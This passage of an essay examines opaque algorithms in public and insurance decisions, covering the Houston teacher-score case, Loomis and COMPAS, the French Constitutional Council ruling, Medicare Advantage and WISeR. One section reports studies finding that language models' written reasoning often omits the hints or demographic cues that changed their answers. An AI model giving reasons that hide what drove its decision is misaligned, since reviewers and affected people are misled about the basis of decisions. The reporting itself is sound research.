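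The district also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. For example, if three teachers' classes gain 4, 6 and 8 points, the average is 6 and the second teacher is average. If the first teacher then proves that her class really gained 10, the average rises to 8 and the second teacher is now two points below it, although his class's gain hasn't changed. In a large district each correction would move the other scores only slightly, but the district used scores to two decimal places. Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

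He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. If the laboratory had kept the samples, the controllers could have had a second laboratory test them without needing to understand the chemistry, but the teachers had no equivalent way to get an independent check.

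The district argued that a hearing officer could disregard the score. Smith thought it "beggars belief" that an officer would feel free to do so when the district defined ineffective teachers by that score. The union's president had identified twelve members whose contracts the district ended because of low scores. All twelve had resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings, so the right to a hearing had not protected them.

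Smith's remedy left the company's trade secrets protected. He held that a public agency must give up the policy if it can't give people due process while using a secret algorithm.

The ruling is narrower than is often assumed. The court let one claim go to trial and rejected the others, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The teachers' own expert had accepted that the two were correlated, and the constitutional standard allows crude measures. By "accuracy", Smith meant only that the company had calculated the score correctly by its own method from the right data. The court might therefore have upheld a published formula even if it measured teaching badly.

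The district settled the case before trial in October 2017 and paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It also agreed to set up a panel, including teachers, to discuss how the district appraises them, according to the AFT, the national teachers' union.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

The Wisconsin judges who heard Eric Loomis's appeal a year earlier accepted a risk score calculated by a secret method. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the tool that produced the score, rated him a high risk on all three scales. The trial judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

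In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court's majority accepted that Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed the facts. But he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, including the answer that he had been arrested 12 times. He could also argue that other information showed the score was wrong. The court considered this enough because a judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor.

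The court left Loomis in the same position as the reviewer at the benefit agency, except that he couldn't run the model again. He could have corrected a wrong arrest count, but he couldn't have shown that the model gave a correct count too much weight.

The court knew that the evidence on COMPAS was mixed. A 2007 report to California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A second Californian study, in 2010, gave its general scale a value of 0.70, the conventional minimum, while its violence scale fell short. A value of 0.70 means that when the program scores two randomly chosen prisoners, one who reoffended and one who didn't, it gives the first a higher score 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Wisconsin had not yet tested the program on its own population.

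The court therefore ordered that every report carry warnings about the secret weights, the lack of a Wisconsin study, possible racial disparities and the need to keep the program up to date. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help her decide what to do with a score of eight out of ten, because she still can't know whether the defendant should have scored seven or three.

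The judges had the same problem. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that few answers about the program had been available and that her colleagues had refused to let its maker file a brief. She would have required trial judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. That would be hard for a trial judge, since the state's highest court could not get the answers.

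The two cases can be reconciled. Houston had a policy of removing people because of the score, while Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. The outcome then depends on whether a court believes such a statement, which judges can rarely test.

### The French ruling on self-learning algorithms

France's Constitutional Council went further than either American court. In June 2018 it reviewed a data protection law that allows public authorities to take individual decisions solely by algorithm. Opponents argued that authorities would hand their judgement to software, and that software able to rewrite its own rules would leave nobody knowing which rules applied. The Council upheld the law but relied on strict conditions:

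- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request.
- If the authority can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. A court can then demand details of how the algorithm works.
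- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion.

The authority must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. The Council therefore held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

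This leaves room for some machine learning, though people often summarise it as a ban. An agency could train a model on last year's claims, then freeze and approve that version so that it no longer revises its own rules. But the agency would still have to explain each result in detail, and with a large learned model it may well be unable to. The duty to explain probably rules out more systems than the ban on models that revise their own rules.

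The French ruling is also stricter about secrecy than *Loomis*. Wisconsin's court told judges that the score's weights were secret and let them keep using it, whereas a French authority has to involve a person in the decision. But an official who takes some part in the decision and mostly follows the score may still satisfy the French rule.

De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* describes how other countries might respond to a hypothetical case in which a tax office demands more tax and a fraud penalty, giving no reason except that an algorithm flagged the taxpayer. According to the legal experts who considered the case, courts in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands would annul the demand for lack of reasons. A German court could annul it for lack of evidence, and the fraud charge would go to a criminal court, which could not accept the algorithm's output as evidence.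 Estonia allows automatic orders only if a computer can verify every condition for making them.

These are experts' predictions about a case for which there is no other evidence, so they probably make the law look tidier than it is. De Bellis also points to two gaps: French taxpayers may not get to see the source code of fraud-detection software, and the EU's AI Act does not count such software as high-risk, so the Act's right to an explanation would not apply.

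### Ending care in Medicare Advantage

A major current dispute about opaque models in the United States concerns nursing home care, which an older patient may need for weeks after a fall or a stroke. naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used a model called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need care, based on records of earlier patients.

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 over the following year. The families claim the insurer's model is wrong 90 percent of the time, but they base this on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, which is not an error rate. UnitedHealth says the model helps plan care and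 does not decide coverage.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families proceed on breach of contract, since UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling did not settle who made the decisions. Patients of Humana, another large insurer, have brought a similar case over the same model.

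A court can decide the contract claim without examining how the model works. If care ended close to the predicted date for nearly every patient, whatever their doctors had written, it would be hard to believe that clinicians had decided each case. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the model's predictions. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. This does not prove that the model caused the increase, but it gives the families good reason to ask for the records.

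An individual appeal is also more promising here than in Houston. A doctor can examine the patient, read the therapist's notes and decide whether she can manage at home, regardless of the 19-day prediction. Since 2024, federal rules have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, and official guidance says that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care.

### WISeR

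Traditional Medicare, run by the government, has seldom required approval before treatment. On January 1, 2026, it began a trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use artificial intelligence to screen requests for certain services that the government considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. A doctor can ask for approval before treatment or have the company check the claim before Medicare pays.

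The Medicare agency says software may not refuse a request by itself. A licensed clinician has to make that decision, but the clinician works for the contractor. If the contractor refuses a request, the doctor can resubmit it with more evidence as often as she likes. She can also provide the treatment anyway and use Medicare's ordinary appeals if it then refuses to pay.

The contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare saves. In *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger describes this as a system that profits by refusing. The agency replies that it adjusts the payments for the quality and speed of the contractors' work and audits their decisions.

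Steiger's objection applies even if every clinician is honest. Suppose a contractor received 15 percent of the savings. It would earn $1,500 by refusing a $10,000 treatment and nothing by approving it. The contractor can increase refusals without telling clinicians to refuse more, by setting the software to send them more requests or by giving them less time with each. An auditor who read only the refused files might find a sound medical reason in every one and miss both changes.

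The result depends on how well the quality adjustment offsets that incentive. Doctors with no stake in the savings could measure this by checking a random sample of refusals. The model could remain secret, because the doctors would be assessing patients.

### Reasons that a model writes for itself

A large language model can decide a case and also write a page of reasons, but nothing guarantees that those reasons mention what changed the answer. The model produces them in the same way as any other text. The same is true of the long *chains of thought* that newer models write before they answer, which work through a problem in ordinary language. A reviewer may mistake such a text for a log of how the model reached its decision.

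Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint that pointed to one answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Claude's reasoning was longer when it left the hint out, so a reviewer can't treat length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.

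Another experiment came closer to an official decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several models CVs that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's race and sex. When they added realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so a rejected man would have read plausible remarks about his experience.

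Other results are more encouraging. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. Written reasoning therefore seems most reliable when the model could not have reached its answer without it. This may be the case when a model calculates a penalty in several steps, but probably not when it decides that an excuse sounds unconvincing.

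All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. An agency that wants to rely on written reasons still needs results for the model it uses, on cases like its own.

Suppose a tax office lets a language model assess excuses for filing late. The model rejects a man's letter about his hospital stay and gives the missing dates as the reason. The reviewer checks the letter and finds no dates, so the stated reason is true and may be a lawful ground for refusal. But the man writes poor English, and she can't see that the model accepts letters without dates when they are well written.

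If he later sends the dates, she can correct the result. If the letter already contained them, she can see at once that the model made a mistake. In both cases she checks the stated reason against the file. She is wrong only if she also treats it as evidence of what influenced the model. To learn that, somebody has to submit the same letter in better English and see whether the answer changes.

According to Sales, British judges strongly resist new reasons that an official supplies after a decision, because even an honest person may be rationalising. A model's reasons may also be rationalisations, even when it writes them before its answer.

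### Replies, and the errors they leave open

Defenders of opaque models, and critics who want to replace them, offer several replies. Each makes some errors easier to correct than others.

| Arrangement | A wrong fact in the file | A fault in the rule or model | A circumstance the model was not built to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official decides | Correctable | Hard to find, because each official may judge differently | Correctable |
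| An interpretable model decides | Correctable by recalculating | Visible to anyone who examines the rules | Correctable only if the reviewer may depart from the result |
| A reviewer decides afresh without the score | Correctable | Corrected in this case only | Correctable |
| Experts test the results statistically | Usually invisible | Detectable if it affects enough people | Usually invisible |

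Huq and Coglianese, who defend automated decisions more generally, would object that human officials are opaque too. Psychologists have good evidence for this. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. The shoppers said they chose based on quality, and nobody mentioned position. An official who distrusts a badly written letter may be just as unaware that the writing influenced them.

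An official can be questioned, and a new fact may change her mind even if no form has a box for it. But an auditor can test a model on 10,000 altered letters in an afternoon, whereas an official would tire and soon guess the purpose. An opaque model that outsiders may test is therefore easier to examine for hidden prejudice than an official is, but a secret model that nobody may test is worse than either.

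Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, disputes the need for opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that for data in tables, such as criminal records, simple models often predict as well as complex ones. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It says yes if

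- he is a man aged 18 to 20,
- he is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- he has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the rules answer no. On data from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 100 facts. With such a model, Rodríguez could have quickly shown whether the wrong answer mattered. Loomis, with 12 arrests, would probably still have been rated high risk, but he could have told the judge exactly why and argued that old arrests should count for less.

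A readable model can still be inaccurate. In Broward County, both kinds of model misjudged roughly one defendant in three. Rudin's argument is also weaker for photographs and free text, where the most accurate models are usually complex, though few of the decisions in these cases depended on photographs. An agency that wants to use an opaque model on a table of 40 facts should have to show how much accuracy it would lose with a simple one.

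A reviewer can also set the score aside and decide the case without it. This works when the decision depends on facts the reviewer can check, such as whether a patient can climb stairs or a claimant reported his wages. It fails when the score defines what the reviewer is supposed to judge, as in Houston, where an ineffective teacher meant one with a low score. It is also difficult for predictions, because a reviewer cannot learn from any document whether Loomis would have offended again.

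Ignoring the score may also make decisions somewhat less accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it optimally. An ideal reviewer would therefore consider a useful score along with the new facts. Because real reviewers may rely on the score too heavily, they should see it last.

Statistics can reveal unequal treatment even if the model stays closed. ProPublica, a news organisation, compared COMPAS scores in Broward County with what defendants did later. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9 percent of Black defendants had been labelled higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, because similar shares of those with high scores reoffended.

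Both can be true. In an invented example, the program flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

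Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group A. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all of these figures. Statistics can show the disparity, but a legislature or court has to decide whether it is unlawful.

Statistical evidence of bias has to be drawn from many decisions, so the first people a biased model harms can't use it. Even strong evidence may not help an individual. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court considered a study of death sentences in Georgia, which found that defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those whose victims were Black, after allowing for many other factors. The Court assumed the study was valid but still upheld Warren McCleskey's sentence, because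 the figures did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his case.
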